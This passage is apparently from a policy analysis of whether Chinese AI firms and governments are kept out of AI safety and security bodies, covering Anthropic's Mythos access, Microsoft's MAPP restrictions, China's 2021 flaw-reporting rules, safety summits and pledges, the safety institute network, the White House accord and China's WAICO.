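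Anthropic refused the request before the White House knew about it, so the officials' alarm can't explain the refusal, though the company could have anticipated that alarm. That April, some officials were trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk while others negotiated to use Mythos inside the government (Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)), so it was a bad time to be seen helping Beijing. But Anthropic was also withholding the model from the general public because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and that alone is enough to explain the refusal. The request also came from a think tank, so the refusal doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a Chinese company that wanted to scan its own code.

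The US government's role grew over the summer. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government, among others, before the June expansion, but did not say whether officials had approved or rejected any partner. Ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion, the Commerce Department's export-control order took Mythos 5 offline. When Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June, Anthropic and the administration continued the Glasswing expansion, and the department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Anthropic would now risk another order if it admitted a Chinese partner.

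Allies had trouble getting in too. The European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos in early July, days after it signed the Pax Silica declaration. Because close partners were also waiting, the absence of Chinese companies is weak evidence of a rule aimed specifically at China.

### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

Microsoft has restricted what Chinese companies receive through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) without removing them from the programme. Through MAPP, Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its products before releasing fixes, so they can prepare protection for their customers. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and usually get about two weeks' notice, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*.

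In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside organisations. They breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state and investigated whether a MAPP participant had leaked the details. OODA Loop's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* says it was still unclear how the attackers had found the flaws.

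Microsoft restricted the programme that same month. Its spokesperson David Cuddy confirmed in August that the limits applied to participants from any country, including China, that legally requires them to report flaws to the government (Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025)). These companies no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to carry out an attack. Cuddy said they instead get "a more general written description" at the same time as the patches (BornCity's *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities*).

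Chinese companies kept some access to Microsoft's programme for sharing vulnerability information, but lost the advance notice that gave it most of its value. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, therefore overstated the change when it titled its 2025 brief *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information*.

Microsoft had already blamed a Chinese company for a MAPP leak in 2012 and suspected another leak during attacks on its Exchange email servers in 2021, according to the security vendor TecnetOne's *Microsoft Tightens Security After SharePoint Attacks Linked to China*. Microsoft therefore had its own security reason for the restriction, and no US official is publicly known to have asked for it.

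### China's rules on reporting flaws

The reporting duty Cuddy mentioned comes from provisions that two Chinese ministries and the internet regulator issued on 12 July 2021. The provisions took effect that September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them as part of Chinese law.

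Article 5 of the *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* requires product makers, network operators and platforms that collect flaw reports to keep a channel open for such reports. They must also keep logs of what they receive for at least six months, according to HackerOne's English text.

Article 7 worries foreign companies because it requires a company to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it, often well before a fix exists. The ministry must then share the information with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to cyber incidents (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*).

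The rules also bar researchers from releasing code that shows how to exploit a flaw, and from publishing the flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. No one may give information about the flaw to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer (Vumetric, *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, 2021).

Accounts differ on who must report flaws. Vumetric says the duty covers anyone in China who finds one, while Mok describes the duties of network product providers. Regulators appear to read the duty broadly. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that Alibaba did not own. Cary and Del Rosso conclude from this case that researchers must also report flaws they find in other companies' code. If so, a Chinese security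 company that learned of a Windows flaw through MAPP might have to report it.

Critics cite the rules as grounds for exclusion because the reports can reach Chinese intelligence. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners include a contractor for the Chinese military and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concludes that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

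The evidence that the 2021 rules led to more attacks is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and called the rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso share the concern but caution that less than a year of data is not enough to establish a trend.

Under the ban on telling foreigners, a Chinese member of an alliance could receive details of an unpatched flaw in someone else's product, but could not lawfully pass on one it had found, except to the manufacturer. US export controls also limit what a company on the Entity List may receive, so a listed Chinese lab might be unable to give or receive such information, even if every member of the alliance wanted it to.

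Excluding Chinese companies would not be enough to keep unpatched flaws from the Chinese government. Cary and Del Rosso write that the reporting duty covers companies doing business in China, and foreign manufacturers already submit flaws in their own industrial products. An alliance that wanted to keep such flaws from the government would also have to ask its Western members about their Chinese operations.

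### When admitting a member is worth the risk

Admitting a member is worthwhile when the harm it would help prevent exceeds the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage a leak would do. The table applies this rule to four cases using invented numbers. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What the group shares | Harm prevented | Chance of a leak | Damage from a leak | Expected damage | Admit? |
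|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published method for testing models | 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Unpatched flaws, with a member that has no duty to report them | 10 | 2% | 400 | 8 | Yes |
| Unpatched flaws, with a member that must report them to its government | 10 | 9% | 400 | 36 | No |
| A general description of a flaw, sent with the patch | 3 | 9% | 20 | 1.8 | Yes |

Leaking a published safety method does no harm because everyone can already read it, so even a small benefit from sharing it justifies admitting the member.

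With unpatched flaws, the result depends heavily on the chance of a leak. At these values the group should refuse anyone with more than a 2.5% chance of leaking, because 2.5% of 400 is 10. The 9% comes from multiplying an assumed 90% chance that the member reports the flaw to its government by an assumed 10% chance that state hackers then use it before the patch is out. A legal duty to report can therefore change the result even if the member is as honest and careful as any other.

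The last row resembles Microsoft's compromise. A description sent with the patch prevents less harm, but an attacker gains much less from it.

Other assumptions could justify admitting the member. If it protects a very large number of computers, sharing with it might prevent harm worth 40, which exceeds the expected damage of 36. A leak also does less damage if attackers could soon find the flaw on their own. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that reduced the damage from a leak from 400 to 100, the expected damage would be 9, and admitting the member would be just worthwhile. Keeping flaws secret is likely to become less useful as these models spread.

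### Software that both countries use

Opponents of exclusion think its supporters underestimate the harm that Chinese members could prevent. Chinese and Western users run much of the same software, and Chinese researchers find many of its flaws. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) describes China's research community as very productive and treats the supply of its reports as a security matter in its own right. Cary and Del Rosso cite that study's finding that reports from certain Chinese companies fell significantly after the United States put those companies on the Entity List, which means defenders had already lost information because of American restrictions before China's own rules took effect.

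A Chinese cloud company reported a flaw in Log4j, code that organisations all over the world relied on, and the Chinese government punished the company for not reporting it to the ministry. Foreign companies that stop working with Chinese researchers are less likely to receive the next such report.

Microsoft's restriction has a similar drawback. Chinese security companies now start work on protection when Microsoft releases a patch, which is also when attackers can start studying it. The security companies' customers, including any foreign companies with offices in China, are therefore exposed for longer.

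American companies that build on Chinese open models depend on Chinese developers too. Chen and Li write that nearly 200 American startups have asked the government not to cut off access to these models. A serious flaw in Qwen or Kimi would be a problem for those companies' customers, and the Chinese developer would be best placed to explain it.

These replies are strongest for sharing finished patches, general warnings and information about flaws in Chinese products. They are weaker for proof-of-concept code, because attackers can use it immediately while defenders can manage without it for two weeks. Glasswing avoids part of the conflict because Chinese users don't need access to Mythos to install the patches its partners write for open-source software.

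### Security reasons and commercial interests

The American labs have a commercial interest in stopping distillation. US officials have estimated that distillation costs them billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person familiar with the findings quoted in The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*. The labs worry that imitations will undercut them on price and take their customers.

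The Forum gives only security reasons in its brief, which does not name China. It argues that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so someone who could not get help with a cyberattack from the original might get it from the copy. Meserole added in June that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their AI development, and state-linked hackers could then use the results against the United States.

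These concerns have some support outside the labs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese rivals (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Just Security argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping copied capabilities out of the Chinese military, regardless of American companies' profits. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, however, told Chen and Li that Washington habitually confuses commercial competition with national security.

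Both motives are probably real, and both would lead a lab to act the same way on distillation. Their effects differ more for other information. A lab concerned only with safety would want Chinese developers to receive warnings about biological weapons and adopt its testing methods, since a dangerous Chinese model would threaten everyone, while a lab concerned only with profit would see little reason to help. The Forum publishes much of its safety guidance, which fits the security explanation, but it keeps its private warnings among six American companies, which fits either explanation.

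OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete but still share information through the Forum, so rivalry alone cannot explain it. However, competitors can also cooperate to protect a market. Singh warns in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’* that Glasswing could break antitrust law, and calls for oversight to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel.

Antitrust law also gives the government influence over what the labs do together. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that reveals business details or affects prices. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) argues that this exception has made AI companies cautious, since evidence of distillation can include a lot of customer data.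 It calls for new guidance and more government involvement. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls, and said such guidance would be especially valuable for distillation.

The companies seem to have acted before the government did. OpenAI and Anthropic made their accusations in February, and the cooperation through the Forum became public on 6 April, more than two weeks before Kratsios promised in his memo to help companies coordinate. The memo is therefore unlikely to have caused the Forum's work, though the government may have encouraged it privately before then. The White House's 2025 action plan had proposed a centre for sharing information about AI threats, but by February 2026 officials had no timeline for setting it up.

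The government has since backed the labs' complaint. In the September advisory, the security agencies alleged that the six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and that the Chinese government likely knew (Defense One). A lab can cite that warning whether it fears misuse or wants to keep out a cheaper competitor. If officials also give companies legal protection for sharing information about Chinese distillation, the labs will have another reason to exclude the accused companies, even if no official asks them to.

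## Safety summits, institutes and company pledges

Summit hosts and pledge sponsors handle few secrets, so fear of leaks gives them little reason to exclude Chinese companies. Their records also go back further than those of most other bodies. The first AI safety summit took place in November 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, so his current administration cannot have caused Chinese absences from that period.

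### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government invited China to the first summit, at Bletchley Park. The UK government's attendance list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the Chinese government, Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions of AI safety.

The recorded objections to China's invitation came from British politicians. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak urging him to reconsider it and work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The Independent quoted another Conservative, Iain Duncan Smith, calling the invitation "astonishing". Sunak replied that a serious strategy for AI had to try to engage all the leading AI powers.

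Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, shared the opening stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. The US and China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on identifying and reducing AI risks.

Britain was more guarded about China on the second day, when Sunak chaired a smaller meeting for "like-minded" governments. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, had said that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Wu did not appear in the handshakes or the group photograph, evidently because Britain had kept China out of the public part of the day. But his ministry said the next day that he had attended the meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not*.

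There may be reasons besides British caution. China did not support that day's agreement on testing AI models, and its ministry declined to say why. Wu was also junior to the other participants, which matters in diplomatic protocol.

Henshall (2023), in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported that Washington already preferred to coordinate with a small group of close partners through forums such as the G7, while reserving advanced AI for allies and using export controls against rivals. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 took much the same approach.

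### Seoul, May 2024

On 14 May 2024, a Biden administration delegation from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments also met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI risk and safety, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024).

A week later Britain and South Korea opened the second summit, in Seoul. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the Chinese government, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI among the participants. Alibaba was no longer on the list, and neither were Nvidia and Hugging Face. The hosts had cut the industry section from 40 names to 18, so Alibaba's absence is weak evidence of a harder line on China.

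China attended the AI Seoul Summit but did not sign its main government texts. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). India and Switzerland, which also took part, did not sign it either. The law firm Freshfields counted 27 countries and the EU behind the ministerial statement's plan to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and noted that China was not one of them. It is unclear whether the hosts asked China to sign or whether China refused.

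The hosts sought Chinese companies for their other project, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments on the summit's first day, including Zhipu, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List eight months later. The UK government stressed that companies from China and the UAE had made the strongest promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

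Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought the commitments needed support from the world's second AI power. Only Zhipu signed. The hosts did not shut out Tencent, which attended the summit but did not sign. Singer thinks the other companies may have been interested, but their reasons for not signing are not public.

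More Chinese companies joined after Trump took office. MiniMax and 01.ai signed on 7 February 2025, less than three weeks after his inauguration, along with Nvidia and the American startup Magic, MLex (2025) reported. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) confirms that Britain, which still maintained the list, added organisations that day. Nvidia was evidently willing to be listed alongside Chinese developers. A year and a half later, American security agencies named MiniMax in their advisory on distillation.

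Each signatory had promised to publish a policy explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had done so, none of them Chinese, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the eight that had not, three were Chinese and five were from other countries. The lack of a published policy could still hurt a Chinese applicant to the Frontier Model Forum, which asks for published guidelines on evaluating and reducing risks.

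### The institute network, November 2024

In Seoul, a group of governments also agreed to connect their AI safety institutes. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed its members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

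Asked about China two months earlier, Raimondo told the Associated Press that her department was still working out which other scientists might come, and that every country should be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in bioterrorism, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. Some Chinese experts joined some of the meetings as individuals.

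The closest thing to a public American statement against Chinese membership was a recorded speech to the meeting by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. TIME reported that he warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road". Schumer did not speak for the administration, and his warning was about setting rules rather than attending technical meetings.

DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) sets out three explanations that observers discussed privately at the time:

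- Chinese officials had been slow to create an institute, so there was nobody to send.
- The organisers wanted only like-minded partners.
- Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then receiving no invitation.

DigiChina concludes that China was absent from the network at least partly because it had no official AI safety institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for that role that year, and months passed without a decision (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). However, the network's founding members included "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, and several Chinese state-backed organisations already did similar work, so the lack of an institute would have been a small obstacle if both sides had wanted China in the network.

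The third explanation depends on the second, because Beijing had reason to fear embarrassment only if it doubted that it would be welcome. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* describes that doubt and adds that copying an American and British model fit poorly with China's ambition to lead on AI governance.

The Biden administration had more influence than anyone else over who was invited, since it hosted the first meeting and its institute chaired the network. It had also shown in Geneva that it was willing to discuss AI safety with China separately. But no published document shows that the administration rejected China or that China asked to join, so the reason for China's absence is unknown.

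### The Chinese industry's own pledge

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made similar promises at home by signing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort. Only Zhipu had signed both these and the Seoul commitments.

Singer found the two texts similar, and in places identical, and concluded that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. In both, companies promise to have testers deliberately try to make a model cause harm (red-teaming), set up internal structures responsible for safety, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research into the risks.

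The Seoul and Chinese commitments differ mainly on red lines, the risks a company will not accept. The Seoul signatories agreed to define these risks and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed a line. The Chinese commitments put less weight on red lines and more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and they include a promise of safety measures for open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines might have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government was relying on AI for economic growth. The two texts set out similar procedures, but a Chinese company could sign the domestic one without accepting the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge.

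The companies renewed their commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced models. DeepSeek did not take part in this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

Most of the large Chinese developers were willing to make public safety promises, even though they did not sign the international version. Chinese officials often start a domestic project before joining an international one, because policies with visibly Chinese roots are easier to defend at home. That habit, rather than US pressure, could explain some of the missing signatures in Seoul.

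### Paris and China's counterpart institute

In February 2025, two months after the companies first made their pledge, China presented a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. China signed the summit's closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined to.

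CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, and its Chinese name describes it as a network. Its members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Its address is at Tsinghua, and several of its leading figures come from Tsinghua, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public spokesperson.

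CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI risk. It leaves testing to its members, while the American and British institutes test advanced models themselves. In October 2025 it still had no staff or budget of its own, although an official at China's main economic planning agency had confirmed that the government supported it. According to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, a loose network with no secretariat was unlikely to matter much without a clear agenda and real authority.

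None of the eight members is an AI company. If CnAISDA joined the international network, DeepSeek and Alibaba would still not have a seat, though Chinese experts could pass on what they learned about testing methods. They can already learn some of this without membership. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, when it published its own evaluations of Chinese and foreign models in 2025.

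The month after the Paris launch, the Trump administration put BAAI, a member of China's main AI safety organisation, on the Entity List. Unlike Zhipu's listing, this one dates from Trump's second term, but it also restricts technology transfers and not meetings. AI Frontiers still expected it to discourage contact, because the line between the two is unclear in a subject as technical as AI.

### The network under Trump

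The administration stayed in the institute network after renaming its own institute CAISI. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego, where they dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator.

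Discussions continued at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Shortly beforehand, NIST (2026), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network and to press for rigorous measurement. This promise concerns the content of the work, so other members can infer little from it about how the US government would react to a Chinese application.

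The network still had the same ten members when it met again in Seoul later that year, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They had just finished their first guidance for outside evaluators, on matters such as choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guidance is public, so Chinese laboratories can use it, but China misses the discussions in which members decide what good practice is, as well as anything too sensitive to publish. Canada's institute, for example, advises being open about methods but keeping test questions on chemical and biological weapons secret.

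Like China, India is not among the network's ten members, which makes it harder to argue that Trump's officials are keeping China out. India is outside even though it announced its own institute in January 2025, a few weeks before CnAISDA appeared, and then hosted the 2026 summit and signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration. The network may have stopped growing, which would also explain China's continued absence, but India may have had its own reasons for staying outside.

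### The call for a US-led coalition

By 2026 American companies were among those pressing for smaller groups. On 17 June, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules and standards. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) cites a CNBC source as saying that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the countries to cooperate on access to advanced models and on chip trade, and to exclude China.

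The three may not have agreed about China. The account of the lunch, which relies on unnamed sources, attributes the specific request to exclude China to Amodei. OpenAI gave reporters some of Sam Altman's remarks, and these don't rule out China. He asked for "an international forum" that would set "globally accepted standards" and give nations a place to cooperate.

Amodei's proposal was about countries, but it would affect Chinese companies directly. Their government would have no say over the standards, and they could not get access to the most capable American models through the coalition. No one has reported that the US government asked for the proposal. If the CNBC source is right, the head of an American AI company was asking governments to exclude China, whereas the usual account is that the US government applies the pressure.

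Five days earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to take its two strongest models offline, which gave Amodei good reason to show that he shared Washington's concerns. But Anthropic's caution about China predated the order. It had refused the Chinese request for access to Mythos that spring.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary pledge, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

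The accord calls for four layers of control over advanced models:

1. Internal controls track a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

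The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice for AI safety, so it could grow into a lasting AI security body.

The reported terms do not mention China or nationality. No Chinese company signed, but neither did Microsoft or Amazon, and a Chinese developer could adopt all four layers without anyone's permission. Taking part in the meetings would be harder. Three weeks before the ceremony, US agencies had accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and it seems very unlikely that the White House would invite any of them to sign beside the president. This is a judgement about the politics, since no Chinese company is known to have asked for a place and there is no report that the administration discussed one.

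The change of sponsor matters more here than the wording of the pledges. Britain and South Korea wanted Chinese signatures in 2024 because they were trying to build a global commitment. Two years later the White House gathered American companies for an American pledge, and Chinese participation may never have come up.

### Inherited or new

The cases differ in who controlled entry and in how much the record reveals about the reason for a Chinese absence.

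| Case | Who controlled entry | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Biden administration** | | |
| Bletchley, second day | Britain | Partial exclusion by Britain, with no known US request |
| Seoul government statements | Britain and South Korea | Absence, cause unknown |
| Seoul company pledge, 2024 | Britain and South Korea | Open to Chinese companies, and one signed |
| Institute network at its founding | The founding governments, with the US as host | Absence, cause unknown |
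| **Trump administration** | | |
| Seoul company pledge, 2025 | Britain | Two more Chinese companies signed |
| Institute network since 2025 | The ten members | Continued absence, cause unknown |
| US-led coalition on AI rules | None, as it was only a proposal | An American executive reportedly asked for exclusion |
| White House accord | The White House | Only American signatories, with no known Chinese request |

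Trump's administration inherited most of this pattern. Before he took office, China was already outside the institute network, and the US government already preferred to work with a small group of allies. However, the evidence does not show that Biden's officials excluded China from the network.

The Biden administration sent officials to Geneva to discuss AI safety with China, while the Trump administration put a member of CnAISDA on the Entity List in March 2025. Trump and Xi have since agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, so the two administrations' approaches differ less than they did in 2025. The sponsor of the newest company pledge has little interest in having Chinese companies sign it.

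Before CnAISDA's launch, the simplest explanation for China's absence from the network was that it had no organisation to send. Its continued absence could mean that members have kept it out, that it has not applied, or that nobody new is joining. If the network admitted India but turned down a Chinese application, that would be much stronger evidence of exclusion than the fact that it still has the same ten members.

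## China's own restrictions and its rival organisation

There is no report of a Chinese application to the institute network, the Frontier Model Forum or the Open Secure AI Alliance. Chinese developers may expect a refusal, they may prefer to stay out, or their government may want them to. Meanwhile, Beijing has put its diplomatic effort into its own organisation.

### Meetings that Chinese companies declined

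In July 2026 a bipartisan delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai to gather material for its annual report. It was the first visit of its kind in seven years. The delegates met government officials, diplomats, think tank experts and business representatives. Afterwards the commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said they had failed to get many of the meetings they sought, including with some of China's leading technology companies. He called this "itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

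Analysts took the refusals as a sign that Beijing had become more selective in its AI diplomacy. Razdan sees a paradox in the two governments pursuing a dialogue on AI safety while many of the channels that once helped them understand each other are narrowing.

The companies had reasons of their own to decline. The commission studies the national security risks of trade with China, and its delegates arrived as the White House was accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models. Anything an executive told them could have ended up in a report to Congress. It is also unclear from Kuiken's remark whether officials told the companies to refuse. The episode is therefore good evidence that some large Chinese companies did not want to talk to advisers to Congress that month, but weak evidence that they would turn down a technical forum run by other companies.

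### Travel advice and Baidu's departure

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials worried that the travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that Washington could have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations, as they believed it had done with a Huawei executive in Canada.

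The advice concerned travel rather than membership, and it was not a ban. Still, it is hard for a company to take part in an alliance that meets mainly in San Francisco or Washington if its senior engineers can't safely attend. The two reported motives also show why China's choices are hard to separate from American pressure. China would have reason to guard its technical secrets even if relations were good, but the fear of detention is a reaction to earlier US actions.

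The best-known case of a Chinese company leaving a US-led AI body is Baidu's departure from the Partnership on AI in 2020. The partnership is an American non-profit in which companies and civil society groups discuss the responsible use of AI. Baidu, the search company, had joined in 2018 as its first Chinese member. It cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure as its reasons for leaving, according to Wired.

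That explanation is hard to test. Membership fees are a small expense for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue, and relations between the two countries were deteriorating at the time, a year after Huawei's listing. But companies do drop minor memberships to cut costs, and there is no public record of either government asking Baidu to leave. Baidu's admission is firmer evidence, because it shows that during Trump's first term an American-led body whose members included large American technology companies was willing to accept a Chinese company.

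### Talks about limiting foreign access to Chinese models

Beijing may also start to restrict the models themselves. Bloomberg reported in July 2026, in an article carried by Advisor Perspectives, that Chinese officials had recently met with Alibaba and other companies to discuss reducing the security risks of their increasingly powerful models. One option was to limit foreign access to the best models. The talks were at an early stage, and the officials had no plans to enforce any measures. Alibaba and China's commerce ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

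China has a security reason to consider such a limit regardless of what Washington does. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within a few months, and thought many parts of the Chinese government would be concerned.

Restrictions would hurt China, though. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, Chinese models handled 63% of US traffic in the first week of July, up from less than 10% a year earlier. The figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at MATS Research, told Bloomberg that open models were central to China's strategy for catching up. She expected regulators to adjust their oversight and perhaps save the strictest limits for the most advanced companies.

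A limit could affect only future models, because nobody can recall weights already downloaded. If Beijing treated a company's best model as a national security asset, the company would probably need approval before letting foreign testers examine it or telling a foreign alliance about its weaknesses. The 2021 rules on reporting flaws already prevent Chinese companies from sharing some of that information abroad.

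### WAICO's aims and planned work

Beijing is less hesitant about cooperation that it organises itself. The founding agreement makes WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and global governance, and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

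The organisation's main functions are more practical. They are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan.

Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a Xinhua report, set out the priorities for the work:

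- Helping developing countries build their own AI capacity comes first, through training, joint research, technical cooperation and exchanges on policy.
- WAICO will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage joint industrial and open-source projects.
- In global governance, it will support the United Nations and help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation.

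None of this involves testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing reports of attacks or handling software flaws. Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims, but neither account describes a project devoted to it.

Safety was more prominent when China proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the new body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo, warned that humans could lose control of self-improving AI systems. Chinese and foreign scientists meeting on the sidelines signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines. But these were statements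 by scientists and did not commit WAICO to anything.

WAICO therefore competes less directly with existing AI security bodies than its reputation as a rival suggests. Its announced programme includes nothing that would replace the Frontier Model Forum or FIRST for a Chinese lab that wanted warnings about a new kind of attack. WAICO could become a more direct competitor if its work on standards led it to write methods for testing models, which would overlap with the institute network's work.

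The organisation also has to start operating. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first member to do so, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry still spoke of starting the organisation's work, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed an order accepting the agreement, according to Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

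### Members, governing bodies and companies

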